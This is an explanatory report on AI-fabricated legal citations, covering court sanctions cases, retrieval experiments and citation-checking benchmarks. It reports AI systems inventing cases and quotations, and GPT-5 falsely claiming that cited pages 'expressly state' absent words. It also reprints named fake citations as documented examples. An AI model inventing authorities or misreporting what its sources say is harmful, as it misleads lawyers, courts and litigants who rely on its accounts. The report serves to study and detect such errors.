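Courts have found false citations in filings by lawyers who used these products. Such incidents can show that a type of error happens, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody knows how many accurate filings the same products helped to write.

The best evidence that a retrieval product can supply an invented case comes from *Flowz Digital LLC v. Caroline Dalal* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The judge could not find one of the cases cited in a brief, *Shell Petroleum N.V. v. Republic of Costa Rica*, and doubted the relevance of two real ones. The lawyer had cited *In re Daou Systems* on the difference between direct and derivative claims, which that decision did not address. Charlotin reports in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, that the lawyer named Lexis+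 AI as the tool and pointed out that LexisNexis had marketed it as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". The lawyer had to pay $3,500, according to a later order in *Twist it Up v. Annie International*.

There is some doubt even here, because the order to show cause doesn't name the tool and the lawyer said he had used AI only in the early stages of drafting. The LexisNexis promise covered linked citations, and the order doesn't indicate whether *Shell Petroleum* was linked in the tool's answer. A product might leave a case name unlinked if its search had never retrieved the case.

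In other incidents, lawyers used several tools at once. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a special master appointed by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) found errors in about nine of a brief's 27 citations, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyer who wrote the outline for the brief said in a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal that he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, so we can't tell which tool invented the cases. Lawyers at a second firm then copied the citations from his outline into the brief without opening the cases. Charlotin's database also includes *USA v. Burke*, where a lawyer used Westlaw's AI tools together with GPT-4.5. The lawyer's motion contained 13 false quotations from cases, but the database lists no invented case.

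In *Mahala v. Clalit*, an Israeli class action, counsel blamed citation errors on Takdin AI, an AI-enabled legal database. According to Charlotin, at least eight citations were fictitious or unrelated to the argument, and one was to an overturned decision that was clearly marked as such.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) gives the fullest account of how a lawyer used such a product. The lawyer was arguing on appeal that his client should not receive a longer sentence for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw's product range, and had it draft the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours but did not properly check it.

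Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three of the quotations were fabricated. The brief also misstated the outcome of *United States v. Washington*, where the court had upheld a similar increase, not reversed it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had overturned an increase on a narrow point about how to count participants, and the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor. The brief quoted the case as finding no evidence that he had supervised anyone.

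The judges searched for the same or similar words in other authorities and found none, so the false quotations don't seem to be inner citations that the model attached to the wrong case. The wording could have come from the uploaded trial documents, which may have contained the defence's own arguments, or the model may have made it up. The judges didn't settle which, or state whether CoCounsel had retrieved the text of *Washington* or *Anthony*.

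The judges had ordered the lawyer to explain who wrote the briefs, whether he had used AI and how he had checked the citations, and to hand over a copy of each authority. They did not ask for a record of the passages CoCounsel had given its model. That record would show whether the model had misread *Washington* or had never seen it.

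## When the supplied text omits a controlling case or is very long

A model can go wrong even when every document in its prompt is genuine and quoted correctly, because the deciding authority may be missing. Murugapandian (2026), in *Reasoning Over Recall*, tested this by giving three models legal rules without the case law that limits or interprets them. Accuracy fell from 87% with no legal text to 78% with the incomplete text. Nearly all of the fall came from hearsay questions, and the answer key for them casts doubt on Murugapandian's explanation.

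### A statute without its case law

The 239 questions came from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks with known answers. They cover hearsay, the distinctiveness of trademarks, and personal jurisdiction, which is a court's power over a particular defendant. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, answered each question once without retrieved text and once with text from a search system that blocked a key authority. For hearsay, the system could return the Federal Rules of Evidence but not *Crawford v. Washington*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision.

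Each model also answered in three judicial personas, which Murugapandian's *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* describes. The textualist follows the ordinary meaning of the words, the purposivist looks to the law's aim, and the legal realist gives most weight to practical results. That makes

239 questions × 3 models × 3 personas × 2 conditions = 4,302 runs

A program counted an answer as correct only if it matched the LegalBench label exactly. Murugapandian's talk *Judgement Day* (2026) breaks down the results by subject:

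| Subject | Questions | Change in accuracy with incomplete text |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 94 | −21 points (77% to 56%) |
| Trademarks | 95 | 0 |
| Personal jurisdiction | 50 | −2 points |

Hearsay accounts for about 95% of the overall fall when each subject is weighted by its number of questions. *Reasoning Over Recall* says that models did worse on all three subjects, but that doesn't match these figures.

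The 87% can't be an average of the three models' scores either, because they scored 85%, 86% and 81% without text. Murugapandian calls it "ensemble accuracy", so it may be a majority vote. The individual models lost six to nine points.

Murugapandian did no significance tests, but the hearsay result is probably not due to chance. If those scores are also majority votes, the model answered 72 of 94 questions correctly without the text and 53 with it. The evidence for a real effect would be weakest if the text had corrected all 22 wrong answers and made 41 right ones wrong, but even that split would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02).

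The personas also made a difference. DeepSeek R1 lost 12.1 points with a textualist persona, while Gemini lost 3.8 with a legal realist one. An instruction to rely strictly on the supplied authorities might have a similar effect to the textualist persona, though the experiment didn't test this.

### How a true rule can mislead

Murugapandian's explanation is that the models had learned about *Crawford* in training but stopped applying it once they had the text of the Rules. To illustrate how this could happen, suppose a woman tells a police officer that her neighbour attacked her. The danger has passed, but she is still very upset. She doesn't testify at the neighbour's criminal trial, and his lawyer has never had a chance to cross-examine her. Can the officer repeat her words in court?

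1. Her words are hearsay, because she said them outside court and the prosecution wants to use them to prove that they are true.
2. Rule 803 has an exception for "excited utterances", so the rule against hearsay does not exclude them.
3. Under *Crawford*, the Sixth Amendment bars "testimonial" statements by an absent witness unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier opportunity to cross-examine. An account of a past crime given to the police is generally testimonial, so the court must exclude it.

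A model that has Rule 803 but not *Crawford* may stop at step 2 and conclude that the court can admit the statement. Its citation would be real and its description of the exception accurate, so a citation check would probably find no problem. The rule removes only the hearsay objection, and its text doesn't mention the constitutional objection.

### What the hearsay questions ask

A problem with this explanation is that *LegalBench* (2023) defines the task as deciding whether evidence is hearsay, not whether a court can admit it. Hazy Research's *hearsay* page lists three questions: whether there was a statement, whether someone made it outside court, and whether a party is using it to prove that it is true. *Crawford* doesn't affect any of them, so the correct label in the example above would be "hearsay" with or without that case.

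The supplied Rules could have lowered the scores in other ways. A model that reads Rule 803 might answer "not hearsay" because an exception applies, even though a statement within an exception is still hearsay. Rule 801 creates a bigger problem for the answer key because it excludes a party's own statement from the definition of hearsay when the other side offers it as evidence.

In one LegalBench item, reprinted in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025), the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked if he had. The nod is hearsay under the three-question test, but not under Rule 801 if the opposing party offers it against Martin. A model that had read the whole rule could therefore give the better legal answer and be marked wrong.

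Murugapandian checked 25 of the hearsay failures by hand and judged the retrieved text relevant but incomplete in 60% of them and not relevant enough in the other 40%. The experiment didn't include a run that supplied both the Rules and *Crawford*, which would have shown whether omitting *Crawford* mattered. The experiment is decent evidence that adding legal text can lower a model's score, but weak evidence that the missing case was the reason.

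### The right act but the wrong articles

An experiment on Polish law has better controls and measures citations directly. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (Cengiz, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, on 300 multiple-choice questions from the entrance examinations for legal traineeships. For each question, the model had to choose an answer and name the statutory article that supported it.

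| Text supplied | Correct citations |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
| The right article | 70.3% |
| Random articles from the right act | 37.7% |
| Random articles | 25.3% |

Supplying the wrong articles from the right act was worse than supplying nothing. The model got 46 citations wrong that it had got right from memory, and corrected only 18 that it had got wrong (p < 0.001). The wrong citations may not be fabricated, because the scoring method counts a real but wrong article the same as an invented one.

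Cengiz's explanation is that plausible but incorrect provisions displace what the model knows. But random articles, which should be less plausible, harmed performance even more. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to cite whatever is in its prompt, which would also make it likely to copy the citations inside supplied cases.

Without any supplied text, the model chose the correct option for 92.7% of the questions but named the right article for fewer than half. A lawyer who checked only its conclusions would therefore miss most of the bad citations.

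Supplying the right article didn't guarantee a correct citation either. The model had the right article for 264 of the questions but cited something else in at least 53 of them. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) found a similar problem in US state labour law, where the model's citation was right only 77% of the time even when the correct section was among the five retrieved. Retrieving more of the right law may also do little to improve the writing. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exam essays, the best retrieval method found roughly three times as many of the needed provisions as the worst, but the largest corresponding gain in essay score was 4.13 points.

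### When the supplied text cites the missing authority

Sometimes the supplied text refers to the authority that is missing. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built 3,395 multiple-choice questions of this kind from Korean fire-safety law. Each question depends on two linked provisions, and the experiment withheld the second.

In one example, a decree defines a "windowless floor" as one where the total area of suitable openings is no more than 1/30 of the floor area. It refers to Article 119 of a decree under the Building Act for how to measure floor area, and that article measures to the centrelines of the walls. If the prompt contains only the definition, it doesn't specify whether to measure to the centrelines, the inner surfaces or the outside of the building, so the correct choice is "cannot be determined".

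The five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly when given both provisions. When the second provision was missing, the four open models chose "cannot be determined" for 43% to 54% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so for 72%. Further training on legal text made the two Qwen models more accurate when they had both provisions but less likely to abstain when one was missing.

Some of the specific answers may have been right, since a model could have learned Article 119 in training. They still count as failures in the test because nothing in the prompt supports them.

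These questions show a drawback of forbidding every authority outside the supplied set. The reference to Article 119 is an inner citation, and it points to the provision that decides the question. A drafting system under such a ban could leave the point open, which would be safe but unhelpful. It could also state the centreline rule without a source, or credit it to the definition, which doesn't contain it. Crediting the definition would be misattribution, which is worse than the accurate chained citation that the ban would have prevented.

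Allowing chained citations wouldn't have solved the *Crawford* problem, though. Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, before *Crawford*, and the text of Rule 803 doesn't cite the case. The citations inside a source mostly lead to older authorities, while a decision that limits or overrules the source usually comes later. *Crawford* would have to come from the model's training data, in which case the ban would also prohibit citing it, or from a search for later cases.

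A more sensible restriction would let the model list outside authorities as unread leads, separate from the citations in the draft. Someone would then have to read *Crawford* before relying on it, but they would still know that it might matter.

### Invented answers in prompts of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

Supplying more text reduces the chance that the controlling case is missing, but it also lengthens the prompt. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models (which anyone can download) on prompts of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. If each opinion were as long as the average CLERC document, the shortest prompt would hold about ten opinions and the longest about 65.

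Roig generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answered wrongly, typically by inventing an answer.

| Prompt length | Best model | Median of all models tested | Median of the 11 models tested at every length |
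|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 1.19% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 3.19% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| 200,000 tokens | 10.25% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

The medians come from Roig's figures for individual models. Only 11 of the 35 models ran at 200,000 tokens, so the last column gives the fairest comparison. For those 11, the median hardly changed up to 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths but did not run at 200,000 tokens, where Qwen3 Next had the lowest.

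The effect of length varied widely between models. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% at the shortest length to 69.5% at the longest, while Qwen3 Next's rose only from 7.0% to 10.25%. A model that was good at finding facts could still fabricate often. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of the questions about facts in a single document but fabricated answers to about half of the trap questions.

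All of these rates were measured at the temperature (randomness) setting that gave each model its lowest fabrication rate, so the rates would probably be somewhat higher in ordinary use. They may also be unstable. In Roig's earlier *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, compared with 7.0% in the later study. The later study used more questions and selected the best setting, but a difference that large is a reason not to rely on the exact rate for any one model.

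These are wrong answers about documents, not fabricated citations. Roig's questions didn't ask for legal authorities, so the results don't show whether a longer prompt makes a model invent more cases.

Proprietary models can lose accuracy in long prompts too. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions require combining information from many documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. The score measures correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish inventions from omissions or arithmetic errors.

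In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight RAG systems on questions about European data protection law and a national civil law. They found hallucinations in fewer than 10% of the best system's responses and nearly half of the worst system's. All eight systems use retrieval, so a buyer can learn little about a system's reliability just from knowing that it uses retrieval.

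### Whole documents or selected passages

Supplying only selected passages, as CLERC did, can avoid long prompts. The closest legal comparison of whole documents with passages concerns contracts rather than cases. *Inject or Navigate?* (Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt containing six whole contracts, about 163,000 tokens, with one containing only the ten clauses that a search ranked highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 18 questions from each prompt. Another Claude model then compared both answers with a reference answer that the researchers had checked against the contracts.

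The judge rated 16 of the 18 pairs as ties and preferred the answer from the whole documents in the other two. Using the selected clauses took 17.3 times fewer input tokens. A tie can mean that both answers were equally wrong, so the ties don't establish that either method was accurate. With only 18 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of ties runs from about 65% to 99%. The researchers work for Syntheia, a company that sells this kind of document index.

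The prompt with the whole documents never did worse than the other prompt, so the extra length did no visible harm at 163,000 tokens. This result is more encouraging than Roig's, but it comes from one strong model. Only two further questions tested whether the model would decline to answer when the contracts had no answer, and both prompts did equally well on those.

The selected clauses lost to the whole documents twice, both times on provisions that depend on several cross-referenced clauses. Hany and colleagues think the search probably ranked some of those clauses outside its top ten, though they haven't confirmed this. A second method gave a model an index of the contracts, including their cross-references, and let it choose which clauses to read. This method tied with the whole documents on all 18 questions. In case law, a search that ranks passages separately could similarly miss a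 test that one opinion relies on but another sets out.

A passage can also lose information about the document it came from. Summary-Augmented Chunking, described in the *Natural Legal Language Processing Workshop (2025)* proceedings, adds a short summary of the whole document to each passage. This greatly reduced how often searches returned passages from the wrong document. The summaries might also help prevent errors like Lexis+ AI's use of a tax court case to answer a bankruptcy question.

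A 200,000-token prompt of whole opinions would contain about 750 inner citations at CLERC's average rate, most of them probably to cases outside the prompt. Neither Roig nor Hany and colleagues counted copied references, so we don't know whether the chained-citation rate rises with prompt length.

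## Varghese: invented cases inside a real court opinion

The citations inside a court opinion usually lead to real decisions, as the one to *Haines* did. But judges writing about fabricated citations often print them to explain what was wrong with them. The best-known example is the 2023 sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, whose appendix contains an entire decision that ChatGPT invented, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A model given this opinion receives a genuine case with fabricated citations inside it.

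### How ChatGPT produced *Varghese*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

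In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel describes the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked for an argument, and the answer cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up.

*Varghese* looked like a federal appeals decision, with a docket number and three real judges, although one of them sits on a different court. The text made little sense because it began with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turned to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and stopped without a conclusion.

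Schwartz looked for the full decision, couldn't find it, and cited it anyway. When Judge Castel ordered copies of the cited cases, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They couldn't produce *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the brief also cited, and said that the court in *Varghese* had cited it. The brief therefore seems to have taken *Zicherman* from *Varghese*, which would be a chained citation made by a lawyer from an invented case. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, their firm, and a colleague who had signed the filings.

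### The citations inside the fake opinion

Castel lists twelve bad citations in *Varghese*. Six are fabricated, and the other six are real cases that do not contain the quoted words or support the point they are cited for.

Two of the fabricated citations look like distorted versions of real ones. *Zicherman* is at 516 U.S. 217, but *Varghese* cites it as 516 F.3d 1237. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, but *Varghese* cites it as 330 B.R. 466. Both citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong reporter and page, so ChatGPT was probably recombining pieces of citations from its training data.

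Different checks catch different errors, as three of the twelve show:

| Check | *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 | *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 | *Begier*, 496 U.S. 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the citation appear in a real court opinion? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a real decision at that volume and page? | Yes, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | Yes, *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* | Yes |
| Is there a real case with that name? | No | Yes | Yes |
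| Do the name and the reference match? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the named case discuss the federal bankruptcy stay? | No such case | No | No |

The first check passes all three because *Mata* is a real opinion and prints all three citations.

### What Westlaw and Lexis did

Castel's PDF had a watermark across *Varghese* telling readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), written by a librarian who was checking Westlaw and Lexis that night, reports that both services at first loaded the full text anyway and added links to the citations in it. The text of *Varghese*, which ChatGPT had told Schwartz was available on both services, stayed there for a few days.

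Both companies then replaced the text of the fake decision with an image and added disclaimers. Readers can still examine the decision, but ordinary text searches and automatic linking should no longer detect it. Castel's own findings still give the names and references of the fake cases in plain text, and the change doesn't affect copies of the opinion elsewhere.

Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning at the top of any decision they know discusses false citations. Westlaw's refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools", and Lexis's to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". They leave the false citations in the text without links, though both have sometimes mistakenly linked a fake case to the real decision at the same reference. Lexis also plans to let users jump to the first suspected citation and see whether the case, the quotation or the holding is false.

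On June 5, 2026, 889 decisions had a warning on Lexis and 797 had one on Westlaw. So at least 92 decisions with a warning on Lexis either had none on Westlaw or weren't on Westlaw at all.

Judges do not seem to have mistaken *Varghese* for a real case. Lexis lists 289 later decisions that cite *Mata*, but UNC Law Library found only one other court that has cited *Varghese*, and that court cited it to illustrate the danger of invented cases.

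### How a model could copy a citation from the opinion

A drafting system could handle the opinion much less well. Suppose a lawyer asks a RAG system whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention deadline. ChatGPT invented *Varghese* in answer to almost exactly that question, so the text of *Varghese* would match the search unusually well and could rank above real decisions that mention the issue only briefly.

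If the system supplies short passages, the model might receive part of *Varghese* without Castel's findings or the warning at the top of the page. Software that extracts text from a PDF can also lose the watermark or separate it from the words it covers. The model could then cite *Varghese* or *Holliday*, and a program that checks the draft against the supplied documents would find an exact match in a federal court opinion.

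This is a prediction, and no model is known to have done it with *Varghese*. But a similar mistake happened within the *Mata* case. Schwartz and his firm hired lawyers to respond to the threat of sanctions, and the first version of that response listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities, the index of sources that a brief relies on. The lawyers soon noticed and corrected it. Castel calls it an innocent mistake that shows the potential for mischief.

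### From a Reddit article to a signed order

Fabricated citations have also entered court orders as if they were law. One route is the proposed order, which a lawyer prepares for the judge to sign. Judges in many US state courts commonly rely on these, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors.

The best-documented example is the California Court of Appeal's *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), a dispute between former partners over a dog called Kyra. The fake case was *Marriage of Twigg*, 34 Cal.3d 926, a reference that belongs to a criminal case. It spread in five steps:

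1. A Reddit article on pet custody described *Twigg* as a "watershed" decision.
2. A friend sent the article to Munoz, who cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court.
3. Munoz won, and the judge told the lawyer for Torres, the losing side, to draft the order. The draft cited *Twigg*.
4. The court signed it.
5. When Torres appealed, Munoz's lawyer cited *Twigg* in her own filings.

Torres's side then told the appeals court that *Twigg* did not exist. Munoz's lawyer called the accusation baseless and supplied two more reporter references and an exact decision date, all false. She later admitted the case was invented and said she had assumed citations in the court's official record "had already been vetted".

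Mixon's *Citation Laundering* (2026) is named for the way a fake authority gains credibility with each official document it appears in. Nobody established whether AI had invented *Twigg*. The lawyer conceded only that some of her false information about the cases may have come from AI tools.

The appeals court held that relying on fictional cases was an abuse of discretion. It let the order stand anyway, because Torres's lawyer had drafted it and didn't object at the time. Munoz's lawyer had to pay $5,000.

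The published opinion has the same problem as *Mata*. To show what the lawyer did, it quotes over 300 words of her filing, including a detailed account of what the Supreme Court "held" in *Twigg*. The quotation is nearly as long as a CLERC passage, so a search system could supply the false account without the court's finding that *Twigg* is not a real case. Even with complete opinions available, the legal research products that Magesh and colleagues tested also presented a party's argument as the court's ruling.

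### Other orders with false citations

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided by the Court of Appeals of Georgia in 2025, a woman wanted to reopen her divorce. Her ex-husband's lawyer opposed this with seven citations, none of which seem to exist. Two of them reappeared in the trial court's order, which that lawyer had apparently prepared. When the woman pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant. The appeals court threw out the order and imposed a $2,500 penalty, the maximum allowed. Unlike Torres, the woman had no part in drafting the order she challenged.

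A more serious example comes from the murder case of Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years and asked for a new trial. Justice Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, explains that the prosecutor used AI to draft the briefs against her request and the proposed order denying it. The signed order contained at least nine citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the point they were cited for. Georgia's Supreme Court threw out the order, barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the new one, and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months.

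*Payne* is also the case where a model is most likely to have done the copying, whereas people passed the citation along in *Torres Campos*. The same false citations appeared in the briefs and in the order, so the prosecutor may have given the software a brief to work from, or she may have pasted them in herself. The opinion doesn't make clear which.

A judge can rely on a false citation even after being warned about it. Spill's *California judge cited and relied on a fictitious case submitted by lawyer*, a repost of a 2026 blog article, describes a California restraining-order case in which one side cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788. The other side replied that no such case existed, but the judge relied on it anyway. The year alone should have raised suspicion, since that volume prints decisions from 2017.

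Courts can also introduce errors themselves. In October 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law and invented quotations among the errors, but no nonexistent cases. Both judges withdrew the orders after litigants noticed the problems, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

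### How many cases are known

Charlotin's database, the largest public count, had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It counts court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, so one entry may cover several filings, and some entries involve false quotations or arguments instead of invented cases. Charlotin notes that the total number of fake citations in filings is necessarily larger. The database omits false citations that nobody catches or that a judge ignores without comment.

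| 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to about November 23 | 117 |

These add up to 1,390, so 2026 already has more cases than all earlier years combined. Yet the quarterly number is falling, and at the current pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. They also lag behind what lawyers are doing now, because a court usually takes weeks or months to rule on a filing.

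Liu and colleagues argued earlier that the problem was not yet correcting itself. The annual totals support this, but the last three quarters suggest that the problem has started to correct itself.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientists copied references without reading them long before chatbots existed. *sciwrite-lint* cites a 2003 study by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who traced misprints in references from paper to paper. Two authors rarely make the same typing error independently, so a repeated misprint is good evidence of copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists without reading the original.

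Fabricated references can spread in the same way, though they are harder to trace. GhostCite found one such reference in 16 papers. Peer review doesn't reliably stop them. The company GPTZero found 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, where three to five reviewers had read each paper.

A lawyer's opponent has a strong motive to look up every citation, while a peer reviewer checks a few at most. A sanctions opinion also identifies the fake cases it prints somewhere in its text, but a published paper presents an invented reference as real, so a model given the paper gets no warning. *sciwrite-lint* tries to catch these references by also checking the bibliographies of the papers that a manuscript cites. It checks whether each listed work exists, but it doesn't download those works or check what they say.

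## Checking a citation against the text of the cited case

Liu and colleagues point out that a database lookup catches nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but someone has to read the opinion to catch wrong pincites, false quotations and misattributions. When language models did this reading in recent tests, they often approved pages that did not support the point they were cited for, and rejected many correct citations.

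### The right case but the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* tests fairly directly whether models use the text of a cited case when given it. Fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read paragraphs with one citation marked, along with text from the cited case, and decided whether that text supported the paragraph's claim. If the citation pointed to a specific page (a pincite), the model received only that page of the case.

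About 2,000 of the citations came from the court opinions in CLERC, and a few hundred more came from BriefMe, a collection of US Supreme Court briefs. The test used only citations that directly support a legal point, and it replaced them with three kinds of wrong citation:

- easy: a case from an unrelated document
- medium: another case cited earlier in the same opinion (CLERC only)
- hard: the same case with a different pincite

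The table shows the results on court opinions for six of the configurations. The last column is the false alarm rate, the share of correct citations that the model rejected.

| Model | Easy errors caught | Medium errors caught | Hard errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
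| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

All fourteen configurations caught nearly all of the unrelated cases, but none caught more than 61% of the wrong pages in opinions. They did better on briefs, catching 52% to 83%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which caught only 48.5% of the wrong pages in opinions without it.

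GPT-4o has the highest score on wrong pages mainly because it rejects so many citations of every kind. Dividing the share of wrong pages caught by the false alarm rate gives a fairer comparison. This ratio is 8.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means it was about nine times as likely to reject a citation with a wrong page as a correct one. The ratio is 4.8 for GPT-5 and 1.7 for GPT-4o. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was the best of the fourteen models at distinguishing wrong pages from correct citations, although it caught the fewest wrong pages.

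These scores may be somewhat too low. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the test's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A court sometimes repeats a rule on several pages, so some of the pages counted as wrong probably support the claim. The test also predates the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Reporting words that are not on the page

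The models also had to give a reason for each decision. For about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there.

One paragraph cites *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* for the rule that an agency need not justify its discretion "in any particular manner". The test changed the pincite from 462 to 457. GPT-5 accepted the changed pincite and said that page 457 contained the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement". Those words are in *Chenery*, but not on the page that GPT-5 received. They may have come from its training data or from the paragraph it was checking. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanation would have no reason to suspect that the pincite was wrong.

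Most of the hard examples contain a direct quotation. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for one of these, the page lacked the quoted words 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would probably have caught most of them, though it would have to allow for brackets and omitted words.

A text search can also wrongly reject a citation when the quoted words come from a different case. In one item, the court quotes *Rubinstein v. Collins* "(citing *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Sec. Litig.*)" on the need to analyse statements in context. The test changed the *Trump* pincite from page 364 to page 371, which is about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the wrong page and invented a quotation to support it. But the court wrote "citing" rather than "quoting", so the quoted words may not be on page 364 either. The 92% may therefore include some quotations that the correct page doesn't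 contain.

A stricter prompt told the models to look for any quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. On court opinions, this raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also raised their false alarm rates by 1 to 24.5 points. GPT-5 went from catching 55.5% of wrong pages to 68.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. The models mostly just rejected more citations, except for Claude Opus 4.6, which became better at telling wrong pages from correct citations. Its catch rate went from 8.9 to 10.1 times its false alarm rate.

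### An agent that finds and reads the opinions

A checker usually has to find the opinion before reading it. LePhantomCite, a benchmark built by Liu and colleagues, tests both steps. It has 1,300 short excerpts, and 1,000 of them come from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. The other 300 contain AI-written statements of what a case held, which the researchers checked by hand in Westlaw. Many of the excerpts contain errors of the five types that the researchers found in real filings. The model has to list every incorrect passage.

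The agent first lists the citations, quotations and holdings in an excerpt and marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step, it chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation on CourtListener, searching the web, opening an opinion or searching within it, and then updates the list. It can take up to 30 steps. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt.

GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the errors without tools and 84.4% as an agent. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the model Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of errors that each agent caught on the 390 test excerpts.

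| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name does not match reference | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misattribution | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

These figures come from the October 2026 version of the study. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-5 caught 18.2% of wrong pincites, so older accounts of the benchmark show GPT-5 doing worse on pincites than the current figures do.

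The perfect scores on nonexistent cases probably overstate how well GPT-5 would do on real filings. Liu and colleagues used made-up reporter names to make sure the invented citations were false. A model could spot some of these without looking anything up, but the citations ChatGPT invents usually name real reporters.

Claude Code's 3.6% on pincites is consistent with its 62.8% overall, although it looks like a misprint, especially as the printed margin of error of ±14 points would allow a negative score. The published percentages imply that the test set contains 314 errors, 53 of them wrong pincites. Weighting Claude Code's five scores by the number of errors of each type gives about 62%.

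By the same calculation, 25 of the 49 errors that GPT-5 missed were wrong pincites. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing page numbers in free databases, and 19.9% of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But missing page numbers can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same tools as GPT-5 and caught only 18.9% of the wrong pincites.

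GPT-5 also reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, partly because it kept repeating searches that had already failed. The excerpts contain a median of two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000, so checking a complete brief this way could take thousands of steps.

### Where the false alarms come from

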